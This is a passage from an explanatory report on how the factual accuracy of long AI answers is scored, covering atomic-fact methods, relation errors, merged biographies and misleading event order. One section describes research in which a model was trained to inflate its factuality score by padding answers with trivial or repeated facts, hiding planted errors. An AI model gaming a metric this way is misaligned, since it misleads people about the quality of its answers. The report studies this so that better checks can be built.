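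The other main verifier combined two methods and accepted a fact only if both methods accepted it. It was worse than ChatGPT at judging individual facts, but its overall score was often closer to the correct one because the facts it wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected cancelled out. A verifier can therefore be good for ranking models but too unreliable to show a reader which sentence is wrong.

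Sources can also conflict, but FActScore assumes they agree. *FactReasoner* (Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption and calculates the probability that each fact is true. In one of its examples, a fact starts at 0.5. One passage appears to support it and another, slightly more clearly, to contradict it, so the probability falls to 0.32. A third passage doesn't mention the fact directly but contradicts the second passage, which raises the probability to 0.59, and the fact now counts as supported.

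This method accounts for how passages relate to each other and to the facts, but it does not check whether some facts in the answer justify others. A verifier would need that check to assess the "therefore" in the Drug A answer.

### Averaging the verdicts

FActScore's final step is to divide the number of supported facts by the total. Since this rewards very short answers, SAFE adds a term for length. Marinescu and colleagues set out the formulas, where S is the number of supported facts, N is the total number of facts and K is the number of supported facts required for full recall:

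- precision: P = S ÷ N
- recall: R = S ÷ K, or 1 if S is greater than K
- F1@K = 2PR ÷ (P + R), or 0 if S is 0

F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, a kind of average that stays close to the lower of the two. Suppose an answer has 45 supported facts and 5 unsupported ones, and K is 64. Then:

- P = 45 ÷ 50 = 0.90
- R = 45 ÷ 64 = 0.70
- F1@K = (2 × 0.90 × 0.70) ÷ (0.90 + 0.70) = 0.79

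As long as S is no greater than K, substituting the first two formulas into the third gives a simpler version:

F1@K = 2S ÷ (N + K)

In the example, this is 90 ÷ 114, or 0.79 again. The simpler version shows that the score depends only on how many facts there are and how many have support. Now suppose that one of the 45 supported facts is "Taking Drug A with lithium is dangerous", and the model replaces it with "Drug A is a drug". There are still 45 supported facts out of 50, so the score is still 0.79, even though the answer has lost a fact that could save a patient's life.

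The recall in this formula measures only whether an answer has enough facts, regardless of which facts they are. VeriScore sets K, the number that counts as enough, to the median number of facts that the tested models produce for a given type of prompt. In the 2024 tests, K was 32 for one set of factual prompts and 11 for ordinary conversations with ChatGPT. A model's score therefore depends partly on how much other models write. One version of GPT-3.5 averaged 43.5 on VeriScore, compared with 56.0 for an earlier version. Song and colleagues attribute the later version's lower score to its shorter answers, but they consider it debatable whether longer answers should always score higher.

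Researchers still make these choices with newer models. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore as its main measure, with GPT-5 running the pipeline and K still set to a median.

The final scores can also differ a lot from human judgement. Wan and colleagues annotated 400 long answers and used the human labels to calculate a score of 0.79 on a variant of F1@K. For the same answers, the score was 0.90 with VeriScore, 0.96 with SAFE, and 0.78 with Wan and colleagues' own system.

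Scores from different versions of the same method are not interchangeable. Lage and Ostermann rebuilt FActScore with open models and compared it with two original versions. GPT-4's biographies scored 50.1 per cent on the new version, and 59.9 and 73.1 per cent on the originals. The ranking of ten models was nearly the same on all three, so the method seems much better at comparing models than at measuring how much of a text is true.

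### Scoring the Drug A answer

The invented answer from the start of this report shows how these stages affect a score:

> In a 2021 trial of 400 adults, Drug A lowered blood pressure by 8 points more than placebo over 12 weeks. It also improved kidney function. The drug works in everyone with hypertension, and it has replaced Drug B in the guideline. Strokes will therefore fall.

All six entities in the answer match the source note, so an entity check gives it 100 per cent.

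A careful splitter would find nine facts. Five are about the trial: it took place in 2021, had 400 participants, compared Drug A with a placebo, lasted 12 weeks and found an 8-point difference in blood pressure. The note supports all of these. It does not support the other four:

- Drug A improved kidney function.
- Drug A works in everyone with hypertension.
- Drug A has replaced Drug B in the guideline.
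- Strokes will fall.

The answer now scores 5 out of 9, or 56 per cent. This is a large improvement over the entity check because atomic-fact scoring checks full statements, including the verbs and the word "everyone".

An imprecise splitter could lose most of this improvement. It might shorten the claim about "everyone" to "Drug A works in people with hypertension", which the note supports. It might also split the claim about the guideline into two true facts, that the guideline covers Drug A and that it covers Drug B. If the splitter then discards the last sentence as a prediction, 8 of the 9 remaining facts have support and the score is 89 per cent.

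| Error in the answer | Entity check | Careful splitter | Careless splitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| "improved kidney function" | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| "everyone" | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| "replaced" | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| "therefore" | Missed | Prediction flagged, reasoning not checked | Missed |
| No lithium warning | Missed | Missed | Missed |

The careful splitter's success with the last sentence is partly luck. The verifier flags "Strokes will fall" because the note does not mention strokes. If it could check the wider medical literature, it might accept the prediction, and the score would rise to 6 out of 9 even though the reasoning is just as flawed.

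Even a perfect splitter cannot detect that the lithium warning is missing. Adding the warning would raise the careful splitter's score to 6 out of 10, but so would adding "Hypertension is a medical condition", if the verifier accepted that as common knowledge.

### Padding a text with trivial facts

If trivial facts count as much as important ones, a model can raise its score by adding trivial ones. With 11 obviously true statements added, the Drug A answer would have 16 supported facts out of 20, and its score would rise from 56 to 80 per cent with none of its errors corrected.

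F1@K does not prevent this and can encourage it, because extra facts also raise recall. In the earlier example with 45 supported facts, adding 19 trivial ones would bring the total to 64, the number needed for full recall, and raise the score from 0.79 to 0.96.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Core*, tested how far a model could take this by training Mistral-7B, a small open model, to write biographies full of obvious facts. Its FActScore rose from 54.0 to 83.0 per cent, and its precision under SAFE rose from 61.7 to 84.8 per cent. Even GPT-2, a much older and weaker model, reached a FActScore of 82.2 per cent after the same kind of training. Mistral also reached a FActScore of 78.0 per cent by repeating likely facts in different words.

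They then showed that padding can hide errors. They took ordinary biographies, changed about half of the supported facts into false ones and added trivial or repetitive sentences. With enough padding, the corrupted biographies scored higher than the originals.

Their remedy, Core, filters the facts before the verifier sees them. If one fact implies another, only one of them can stay. Core also gives each fact a weight based on how surprising it is:

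w(c) = −log P(c given generic facts)

The generic facts for a biography might be that its subject is a person, exists and breathes. A claim that is 90 per cent likely given these facts has a weight of about 0.1, while one that is only 1 per cent likely has a weight of about 4.6. Core selects the combination of claims with the greatest total weight and requires enough of them to follow from the original text.

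Core reduced the FActScore of Mistral's trivial biographies from 83.0 to 36.2 per cent, but that of its ordinary biographies only from 54.0 to 49.6 per cent. It is therefore a good defence against obvious padding. But it favours surprising facts, which are not necessarily useful. The colour of Drug A's packaging might be harder to guess than the drug's interaction with lithium, and would then get a greater weight. Core also chooses only among facts already in the answer.

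Another option is to judge the answer's usefulness separately. The training reward in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) adds precision, a bonus for the number of supported claims, and a bonus if a language model prefers the answer to a reference answer. Each additional supported claim adds less to the second term, but trivial claims still increase it. Only the comparison with the reference answer can count against padding.

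### What developers report

AI companies publish test results for new models in documents called system cards. Several recent cards include factuality tests, some of which count claims and others whole answers.

OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from the system card for GPT-5, covers answers to the kinds of questions that people ask ChatGPT. It includes three measures:

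| Model | Incorrect claims | Answers with at least one major incorrect claim | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5 (main) | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The middle column improves on plain atomic-fact scoring because it singles out serious errors. The last column would show if a model made fewer errors only by saying much less. The thinking version of GPT-5, for instance, had about a third of o3's error rate but still made nearly as many correct claims. However, the number of correct claims does not show whether they were the ones users needed, so an answer that omits a vital warning could still score well on all three measures.

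The GPT-5 card also reports results on prompts from FActScore and LongFact. The highest error rate is 5.7 per cent in OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* and 37.7 per cent in *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*, which covers a slightly larger group of models. A low rate on these tests can therefore depend heavily on whether the model can search the web.

According to the AI news site Aigazine, the GPT-5.2 card still reports the rate of incorrect claims and the rate of answers with at least one major error. Aigazine lists these as 0.8 and 5.8 per cent for GPT-5.2, and 1.1 and 7.3 per cent for the thinking version of GPT-5. The earlier chart gave 4.5 and 4.8 per cent for the thinking version of GPT-5. The first rate is now much lower and the second is higher, so the prompts or the grading probably changed between the two cards, which makes comparing rates across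 them unreliable.

Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, released in 2026, relies more on questions with short answers. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of the card, lists scores of 70.2 per cent on SimpleQA Verified and 70.8 per cent on AA-Omniscience, two tests of factual knowledge, measured by the share of correct answers. On a harder multilingual test, the model answered 12.1 per cent of questions incorrectly and said it was unsure on 55.2 per cent. These tests give credit for a correct answer, usually a name, date or number, and can show whether a model admits it does not know. They do not test whether a long answer connects its facts correctly.

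In another test in the same card, Mythos Preview rejected false assumptions in questions 80 per cent of the time. A false assumption can be about a relation or a cause as well as a name, so this test may cover some errors that the short-answer tests do not. But a model that is good at noticing users' mistakes could still make similar ones in its own long answers.

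## Wrong relations between real entities

A long answer can get every name and date right and still connect them wrongly. These relation errors take four main forms:

- A wrong verb: "Earnings decreased from $32.8 million in 2000 to $35.1 million in 2001." They increased.
- Swapped roles: "Aristotle taught Plato." Plato taught Aristotle.
- A wrong membership or attribution: "George Orwell wrote *Brave New World*." Aldous Huxley wrote it.
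- Two people merged into one: "Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970." The first date belongs to a swimmer and the second to a different Dick Hanley, known for American football.

The earnings example comes from *FRED* (Tan, Huang and Wu, 2025), a study of errors in financial answers, and the last example comes from *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024).

A false relation between real entities might get past a checker as follows. An entity check passes "Aristotle taught Plato" because both men existed. A search then returns many pages that mention both, and a lenient verifier accepts the claim because the two names appear near the word "taught". A good model would reject this particular claim because the facts are so well known. Experiments are needed to test whether the explanation holds for more obscure claims.

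### Entities that appear together

*QuCo-RAG* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2025; not the group that created FActScore) provides the best evidence on the role of co-occurrence. Its system determines when a model should stop writing and search for evidence. It reduces each sentence to two entities and a relation, then counts how often the entities appear within the same 1,000 tokens of a training corpus of about 4 trillion tokens. If they never do, the system runs a search and the model rewrites the sentence. The count ignores the relation because people word the same relation in many ways, such as "employed by" and "worked at".

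In one test, a model invented a mother, Anna Żuławski, for the film director Xawery Żuławski. The two names never appear together in the corpus, so the system caught the error. If the model had instead named a real actress from one of his films as his mother, the two names would probably have appeared together at least once, and the claim would have passed.

To find out what the count misses, the researchers took 200 wrong answers from each of two question sets and had GPT-5.2 mark the false sentences:

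| | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA |
|---|---|---|
| False sentences | 183 | 202 |
| Missed by the count | 88 | 107 |
| Missed, with a wrong relation between entities that do appear together | 60 | 63 |
| Caught after adding a check on the relation | 149 | 156 |

The count missed about half of the false sentences, and about 60 to 70 per cent of those had a wrong relation. Nobody planted these errors, so the result supports the first part of the explanation fairly strongly.

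For the last row of the table, the system also searches the corpus for the first entity, the relation and the second entity as one exact phrase when the two entities appear together. This raised the detection rate from about half to about 80 per cent. But a true claim in unusual wording would also fail to match, and the analysis included no true sentences, so it could not measure the false alarm rate. The number of searches rose by 51 per cent on one question set and 39 per cent on the other, while the share of correct final answers rose by only 2.1 and 2.4 percentage points.

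### Are verifiers too lenient?

A language model might still reject a wrong relation that a co-occurrence count would miss, because it can use the wording of the claim as well as the entities named in it. But the older evidence, such as ChatGPT's record as a verifier for FActScore in 2023, suggests that verifiers accepted false claims too often.

Newer verifiers can err towards strictness instead. Wadhwa, Singha Roy and colleagues (2026) asked models to connect people, genes and other entities through chains of relations, such as two racing drivers who belonged to the same team. One of the researchers then checked 346 of these relations using web search and compared the results with the verdicts of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The model caught 94 per cent of the false relations, but it also rejected 23 per cent of the true ones, and nearly half of the relations it called false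 were true. It often misread a relation or lacked information about an obscure entity.

Verifiers also do well when the source plainly contradicts the claim. *When Citations Mislead* (2026) tested models on legal claims and gave them the relevant text. On average, the models correctly judged 86 per cent of the claims in which the researchers had swapped one legal authority for another, and 97 per cent of those that contradicted the scope of the text. They did much worse when the text did not contain what the claim described. The hardest claims cited invented authorities, which is an entity error, so relation errors are not always harder to judge.

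A page that mentions both entities but doesn't describe how they are related is riskier than one that contradicts the claim. Given such a page, a careful verifier would answer that the evidence is insufficient. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) tested four models that could give this answer, and all of them sometimes gave a firm verdict instead. Because the firm verdict could be either "supported" or "refuted", this is evidence of overconfidence, not of a tendency to accept claims.

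The explanation works well for simple checks that look for entities appearing together, but less well for current language models, which can catch many wrong relations if the search finds a passage that shows whether the relation is true.

### Two people with one name

Merged biographies are different because even a perfect verifier can miss them. In the Dick Hanley example, Wikipedia supports both the birth date and the death date, so each passes when checked separately. The error appears only when a reader assumes that both dates belong to the same man.

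Chiang and Lee designed a variant of FActScore, called D-FActScore, to catch this. It first splits the answer into atomic facts, as before. It then puts two facts in the same group if a reader with no other knowledge might think they describe the same person. For each group, it finds the one person on Wikipedia who fits best, and checks every fact in the group against that person's page alone:

D(y) = (1 ÷ |A|) × Σₖ Σₐ I[Cₖ supports a]

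Here A is the list of all facts in answer y. The first sum runs over the groups k, and the second over the facts a in group k. Cₖ is the page chosen for group k. The only change from FActScore is that Cₖ replaces all of Wikipedia.

For example, one answer about John Hemming gave an explorer born in 1935 the schooling of a second John Hemming and the physics degree of a third. It scored 100 per cent on FActScore but 71 per cent on D-FActScore. Clearly describing three separate men would not have lowered either score.

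For the main test, Chiang and Lee collected 500 names that each belong to several people on Wikipedia, 4.6 on average. They gave models five passages retrieved for each name and asked for a biography. Human annotators then scored 100 answers from each of three models:

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | People the answer drew on | People a reader would think it described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% | 2.3 | 2.2 |
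| Llama-2-13b-chat | 94.8% | 78.4% | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| Tulu-v2-13b | 91.9% | 83.2% | 1.7 | 1.3 |

Ordinary FActScore was 6 to 16 points too high. It also ranked Llama above Tulu, while D-FActScore reversed the order. Llama was good at copying sentences from the passages, so each fact was accurate, but it was worse at distinguishing between the people.

These models are long out of date, and the test used names chosen to cause errors, so the figures are weak evidence of how often current models merge different people. They are still good evidence that the scoring method is flawed. The ordinary score was too high even though people did the checking, so a better verifier would not have helped.

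D-FActScore also has limits. An automatic version that used GPT-3.5 to group the facts ranked the three models in the same order as the annotators did, but it gave Llama 86.4 per cent, 8 points more than they did. The method also needs a source like Wikipedia that keeps each person's facts separate, which the open web usually doesn't. And a merged biography still gets credit for every fact about the best-matching person, even though it may give readers a badly wrong picture of that person.

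### Relations that never reach the verifier

Relations can also disappear when a program splits the answer into facts. *VeriFact*, a 2025 system by Xin Liu, Lechen Zhang and colleagues, tries to put them back. (It is unrelated to the clinical checker of the same name.)

The researchers first measured how much information SAFE loses. Four annotators reviewed 451 facts that SAFE had extracted from model answers and judged 12.7 per cent of them incomplete, mostly because a condition was missing or a name or term was ambiguous. They also found an average of 1.24 missing relational facts per answer, or about one for every 20 facts that SAFE extracted.

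"Relational" has a narrower meaning here than in the rest of this section. The annotators looked for lost links of time, cause or condition between statements, not for wrong relations between entities. A splitter is unlikely to lose a wrong relation between entities, because a claim like "Aristotle taught Plato" is already a single short fact and should reach the verifier intact.

VeriFact starts with SAFE's facts and repairs them in three steps:

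1. It compares the facts with the original answer and finds stretches of text that none of them cover.
2. Three language models decide whether each stretch signals a link of time, cause or condition, and whether any extracted fact is incomplete. One vote is enough to flag a problem.
3. A model rewrites the incomplete facts and adds a new fact for each missing link.

Together, the three models found 89 per cent of the incomplete facts and 85 per cent of the missing facts that people had identified. Each model's judgements matched people's rather poorly, but the researchers accepted false alarms because rewriting a fact that was already complete should do little harm.

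They then compared extractors on answers where SAFE often had these problems:

| Extractor | Incomplete facts | Missing relational facts per answer | Human-written facts covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 70.4% | 0.86 | 60.0% |
| SAFE | 56.7% | 1.22 | 77.5% |
| VERIFY | 43.4% | 0.51 | 78.7% |
| VeriFact | 22.5% | 0.76 | 87.1% |

VeriFact had over a third fewer missing links than SAFE. VERIFY, another extractor, had even fewer, partly because it produces fewer and longer facts. GPT-4o counted the problems and was also one of VeriFact's three judges, which could have favoured VeriFact. But a version of VeriFact without GPT-4o did almost as well, so this probably made little difference.

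When people completed the incomplete facts by hand, the verdict changed for 24.9 per cent of those facts. Far fewer counted as supported and many more as contradicted, so scores based on the incomplete versions had been too high. The effect on a typical answer's score would be smaller, because the 24.9 per cent covers only the repaired facts.

The same researchers built FactRBench, which measures factual recall as well as precision. It contains 1,096 questions with lists of facts that a good answer should include. One answer to a question about why English was not the official language of the United States had 100 per cent precision and 34 per cent recall. It correctly said that the country had no official language but did not explain why.

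Across the whole set, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-32B had almost the same precision (83.3 and 82.8 per cent), but GPT-4o had higher recall (52.4 against 44.1 per cent). GPT-4o had an advantage because its own answers supplied some of the reference facts for more than half of the questions. On the remaining questions, where Reddit users wrote the reference answers, Qwen had slightly higher recall (16.9 against 16.5 per cent).

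### Entity and relation errors in the same test

If relation errors are harder to detect than entity errors, detectors should miss more of them in the same dataset. Three studies allow this comparison, each using a language model to insert errors of known types into correct text.

*Halluverse-M3* (Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on answers to questions and summaries of dialogues, in four languages. Tan and colleagues used financial answers and FAVA, a dataset based on Wikipedia. *InFi-Check* (Bai, Si and colleagues, 2026) asked models to check claims about news and encyclopedia articles. The table gives some results as percentages. F1 here combines precision and recall in finding errors of each type.

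| Text | Measure | Model | Entity errors | Relation errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in English | Accuracy | GPT-4o | 96.1 | 86.7 |
| Dialogue summaries in English | Accuracy | GPT-4o | 90.1 | 79.0 |
| FAVA | F1 | o3 | 67.2 | 40.0 |
| FAVA | F1 | GPT-4.1 mini | 34.3 | 39.7 |
| Financial answers | F1 | o3 | 63.8 | 46.6 |
| Financial answers | F1 | GPT-4.1 mini | 19.8 | 55.2 |
| News and encyclopedia claims | Accuracy | o3 | 61.9 | 80.0 |
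| News and encyclopedia claims | Accuracy | GPT-5 | 57.1 | 63.5 |

The first study has the most consistent result, with all 14 models doing worse on relation errors in every language and on both tasks. In English, the gap was 9 to 14 points. But the models saw the original text beside the altered one and had to name the type of change, not notice that something was wrong. GPT-4o, which scored highest, had also inserted the errors.

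In the financial study, relation errors were harder than entity errors for o3 but easier for GPT-4.1 mini. On FAVA, o3 flagged every faulty text, yet its recall was only 32 per cent for relation errors, compared with 70 per cent for entity errors. It may have missed the relation errors or put them in another category. Tan and colleagues suggest that the blurred boundary between entity and relation errors may explain a similar imbalance in one of the models they trained.

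In the third study, most models did better on relation errors (called predicate errors there) than on entity errors. All but one of the entity results are multiples of 1/21, so the test probably contained only about 21 entity errors, too few to establish a difference. Models had more trouble with a type of error created by swapping pronouns or by attributing two subjects' actions to one, which is similar to merging two biographies. GPT-5 identified 42 per cent of these errors and DeepSeek-V3.2 identified 9 per cent.

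The results also do not establish that relation errors are harder in general, because of how the datasets label errors. Changing "Huxley wrote *Brave New World*" to "Orwell wrote *Brave New World*" would typically count as an entity error in these datasets because only a name has changed, even though Orwell was a real author and the mistake is about who wrote the book. The entity column therefore includes many wrong attributions, while the relation column mainly covers wrong verbs, along with some errors of time, cause or comparison.

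### Planted and natural errors

Planted errors may be easier to detect than natural ones. The text around a planted error is usually correct and may conflict with the altered words, whereas a model that has learned something false can write a whole paragraph consistent with it. Planting an error can also leave traces, such as bad grammar. In the Turkish and Hindi parts of Halluverse-M3, changing a relation often made the sentence ungrammatical, and Abdaljalil and colleagues had to remove those examples.

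They may also be harder to find than natural errors, which are sometimes much cruder, because researchers can make them subtle. Bai and colleagues, for instance, replaced names with pronouns and then swapped the pronouns to make the errors less obvious.

A checker's scores can also transfer poorly from one test to another. Bai and colleagues trained a checker on errors planted by their own method. On their own test it scored 92 per cent, compared with 49 per cent for GPT-5. On the FRANK dataset, which contains real errors made by summarization systems, the checker scored 77.2 per cent and GPT-5 scored 76.5 per cent. The FRANK scores measure only whether a checker found an error, not whether it named the right type, so the lead would have shrunk somewhat anyway. Even so, much of the checker's advantage was probably specific to the way the errors were planted.

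Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, argue more generally that the way a benchmark is built determines which clues a detector can use, so scores from different benchmarks are not directly comparable. They also show that the location of an error can be unclear. Researchers who plant an error know which words they changed. But when Belikova and Rykov compared each annotator's marks on model outputs with the majority of the other annotators' marks on the same outputs, the exact-match score averaged only 0.29 out of 1. This problem is especially likely with relation errors. In "Drug A has replaced Drug B", one annotator might mark "replaced" and another the whole sentence, so a detector that agreed with the first could get a lower score for disagreeing with the second.

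## False causal links and misleading order

A text can state a false causal link explicitly with a word such as "because" or "therefore", which an annotator can mark as the error. It can also imply one, without any single word being wrong, by putting true events in an order that makes one look like the result of another.

In discussing the limits of D-FActScore, Chiang and Lee imagine a sentence that states a false causal link outright, claiming that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is the highest mountain in Japan. Both facts are true, so the sentence gets a perfect score if "because" is dropped when it is split into facts. Grouping the facts by subject, as D-FActScore does, would not help, because the page on Tokyo supports one fact and the page on Mount Fuji supports the other. Chiang and Lee acknowledge that neither their method nor earlier ones evaluated this kind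 of error.

Nobody would believe the claim about Mount Fuji, but "Sales rose because the company changed its logo" has the same structure, and a reader who knew that both events had happened might accept it. A splitter can solve part of the problem by keeping the "because", as VeriFact is designed to do, so that the verifier has a causal claim to check. If the text only implies the cause, there is no such word to keep.

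### Lies made of true events

Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, tested whether checkers notice false causal links that are implied by the order of events but never stated. In their opening example, Mike is violent towards Amy, the couple break up, and Amy later goes out with John. A false version includes only events that happened but puts the outing with John first, so Amy seems to have provoked the violence.

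Their benchmark, MontageLie, contains many such texts. It starts from true summaries of books and television episodes, and gpt-4o-mini, a small model from OpenAI, does most of the work:

1. The model splits a summary into separate events and lists them in chronological order.
2. A program shuffles the list to a chosen degree.
3. The model writes up the shuffled events one at a time. At each step, the prompt presents the next event as having happened after all the others and asks for as few changes of wording as possible.

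The third step is gradual because the model often failed to keep the new order when it received the whole list at once.

To measure the shuffling, the program counts inversions, which are pairs of events that appear in the opposite order to the true one. A list of n events has n(n − 1) ÷ 2 pairs, so:

shuffle degree = inversions ÷ (n(n − 1) ÷ 2)

The true order has a degree of 0 and a complete reversal has a degree of 1. Here is an invented example with four events in their true order:

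1. Nina develops a rash.
2. Her doctor prescribes Drug A for her blood pressure.
3. She takes the first tablet.
4. She goes to hospital.

Suppose the program puts them in the order 2, 3, 1, 4. Nina now gets her prescription, takes a tablet, develops a rash and goes to hospital, which makes the drug look dangerous. Only two of the six pairs are in the wrong order (2 before 1, and 3 before 1), so the shuffle degree is 2 ÷ 6, or 0.33.

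MontageLie has four levels of difficulty. Easy lies have a shuffling degree between 0.80 and 0.90, medium ones between 0.55 and 0.65, hard ones between 0.30 and 0.40, and extreme ones between 0.05 and 0.15. Less shuffling makes a lie harder to detect because the text stays closer to the truth. Nina's story would count as hard.

The benchmark has 1,303 instances, each with a source of up to 9,937 words, a true summary and one lie at each level. It also includes a version of every summary and lie that tells the same events differently, for example with a flashback. These versions test whether a checker confuses the order of the sentences with the order of the events. "Nina went to hospital with a rash she had had for weeks" mentions the rash last, but it is clear that the rash came first. The checkers handled this well, giving similar scores to the original and rephrased summaries.

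Two annotators reviewed 200 of the lies. At every level, they judged that at least 96 per cent changed the meaning of the summary and at least 98 per cent kept its main events.

### Checking the order as well as the facts

Zheng and colleagues also built a checker, DoveScore, that considers facts and order together. A language model divides a text into event facts, such as "Dr. Lin submitted her resignation", and descriptive facts, such as "Octopuses have three hearts", which have no place in a sequence. It checks each fact against the source. It then sorts the correct events twice, once into the order that the source gives and once into the order that the text gives. The score is:

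DoveScore = α × E × (1 − shuffle degree) + (1 − α) × D

E is the share of event facts that the source supports, D is the share of descriptive facts it supports, and α is the proportion of all facts that are events. The shuffle degree compares the two sorted lists.

Suppose the shuffled story about Nina also mentions, correctly, that she is a teacher. It then has four events and one descriptive fact, so α is 0.8. All five are true, so E and D are both 1. Its DoveScore is 0.8 × (1 − 0.33) + 0.2, or about 0.73, while its FActScore is 1.

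The table gives AUCs for telling true summaries from false ones. AlignScore is an older method that checks a text sentence by sentence. The "whole text" rows show results for language models that read the full source and summary before giving a rating.

| Method | Easy lies | Extreme lies | Average of four levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore (with gpt-4o-mini) | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| AlignScore | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
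| Llama-3.3-70B, whole text | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3-32B, whole text | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| gpt-4o-mini, whole text | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| DoveScore (with gpt-4o-mini) | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.65 |

FActScore did no better than guessing. The same model did better when given the whole text, so splitting the text into facts removed information the model could have used.

DoveScore's average is more than 8 percentage points above that of the best earlier method that checks a text piece by piece and nearly 15 points above FActScore's, but only 1 point above that of gpt-4o-mini reading the whole text. An AUC of 0.65 means that a random lie still scores higher than a random true summary about a third of the time. Zheng and colleagues say the sorting step most needs work. At the extreme level, even perfect sorting would lower the order term by no more than 0.15, so a few sorting mistakes in a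 true summary could cancel the difference.

DoveScore also checks only whether events are in the right order, not whether one caused another. The sentence about Mount Fuji contains two descriptive facts, so it would still get a perfect score. So would a story that put Nina's tablet and her rash in the right order but added a false "because". *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) similarly criticizes such methods as lists of atomic facts with one extra feature attached.

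### Would a stronger judge do better?

MontageLie does not measure how often models put events in a misleading order by accident. A model wrote the lies by following a set procedure, and the benchmark's recaps of novels and television dramas contain far more events than most answers about medicine or law.

These limits hardly affect the result for FActScore, which ignores the order of facts in any text. The results for whole-text judges are less secure. The judges were small or mid-sized models from 2024 and 2025, which are now well out of date. They had to rate from 1 to 5 whether the summary contained only statements that the source supported, and give only that rating. The prompt didn't mention the order of events. Ties are also common with only five possible ratings, and they pull an AUC towards 0.5. A current model with a prompt about chronology might do much better.

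The closest later test covered more models but measured something different. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models sets of truthful social media posts that suggested a rumour without establishing it. Twelve models accepted the rumours more than 65 per cent of the time. In one case, the posts described a police officer at the start of an attack and later reported his death, and a model concluded that he had been the first victim.

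Another model, given the same posts along with reports from five earlier readers, still accepted 58 to 70 per cent of the rumours, depending on the group of models. The posts were chosen to mislead, so these rates don't measure how often models make this mistake with ordinary news. But they suggest that newer judges can still confuse a plausible connection with an established one.

Hu and colleagues had more success when they checked each post separately to see whether it would establish the claim if it were accurate. Giving four models the results of this check raised the accuracy of their decisions by 5.6 to 29 percentage points. But the check found such a post for only 39 per cent of the claims that were not rumours. A strict version of it would reject claims that follow only from several posts together.

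### How often models turn correlation into cause

Other studies have examined whether models invent causes when no one has inserted a false claim. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2024), in *Are UFOs Driving Innovation?*, gave three models 100 abstracts about pairs of things that rise and fall together by coincidence, such as Will Smith films and electricity generation in Kosovo. The models were told to act as journalists and write a catchy but honest headline for each abstract. Three of the researchers classified the headlines by whether they claimed a correlation, a possible cause or a definite cause.

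Gemini 1.5 Pro produced causal headlines 34 per cent of the time and GPT-4o mini 35 per cent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest rate, close to the 22 per cent rate of exaggeration that an earlier study found in press releases written by people. All three models did worse when the user wrongly described the relationship as causal, and one wrote a headline calling Will Smith's films "the surprising force" behind Kosovo's electricity surge.

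A request for a catchy headline invites exaggeration, and few readers would take that headline literally. In a follow-up, *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) removed the pressure to entertain. They gave the same three models lists of 20 to 100 patients, showing who had taken a treatment and who had recovered. The treatment made no difference in any list. For example, 40% of patients might recover with a pill and 40% without it, an effect of 0.40 − 0.40 = 0.

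The models rated the treatment from 0 (not effective) to 100 (totally effective). Across 1,000 such scenarios, the average rating was 76 for GPT-4o mini, 41 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 33 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Even Gemini gave the correct answer of 0 only about a fifth of the time. The scale may explain part of this, since a model that avoids extreme numbers will never answer 0. Carro and colleagues had no human results from the same task to compare with.

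Newer models can do much better when the question is about causation. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, Okumura (2026) wrote six scenarios in which companies that used AI had better results, but the evidence did not show that AI was the reason. In one, companies that had adopted AI had labour costs 15 per cent lower on average, but they might also have differed in size or industry.

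Each scenario came with two prompts. The academic prompt asked the model to examine the data in terms of causal relationships. The advisory prompt asked what the company should do, in a form suitable for a management meeting. Four models answered each prompt ten times per scenario, giving 480 replies.

Replies received a score from 0 to 3. A reply that treated the correlation as a cause got 0, and one with only a vague reservation got 1. A reply had to name a specific alternative explanation, such as another change made at the same time, to get 2. To get 3, a reply had to explain what better evidence would look like, such as a control group. Okumura counted a score of 2 or more as cautious. In a separate run of the advisory prompts, the models also received a follow-up message asking them to reconsider from the perspective of causal relationships.

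| Model | Cautious replies, academic prompt | Cautious replies, advisory prompt | Cautious replies after the follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 16.7% | 93.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 18.3% | 98.3% |
| GPT 5.5 | 100% | 16.7% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.7% | 6.7% | 73.3% |

Nearly all the cautious advisory replies came from one scenario, where the user asked how to judge another company's experience. In the other five scenarios, the user wanted a recommendation or help explaining one, and only 1 of 200 replies was cautious.

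Okumura attributes the drop to pressure to be helpful, but the experiment can't separate the effect of giving advice from the effect of being reminded about causation, because the academic prompt and the follow-up both mentioned causal relationships and the advisory prompt did not. Another weakness is that Claude Opus 4.7 graded all the replies, including its own. Okumura independently graded 50 replies and agreed with Opus on 90 per cent of them, but all 50 were Opus's own advisory replies.

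The practical lesson holds despite these objections. The models could explain why the evidence was weak, but they rarely did so when a manager asked what to do, which is when the warning would have been most useful. However, some of the low-scoring replies may be better described as omissions than as false causal claims.

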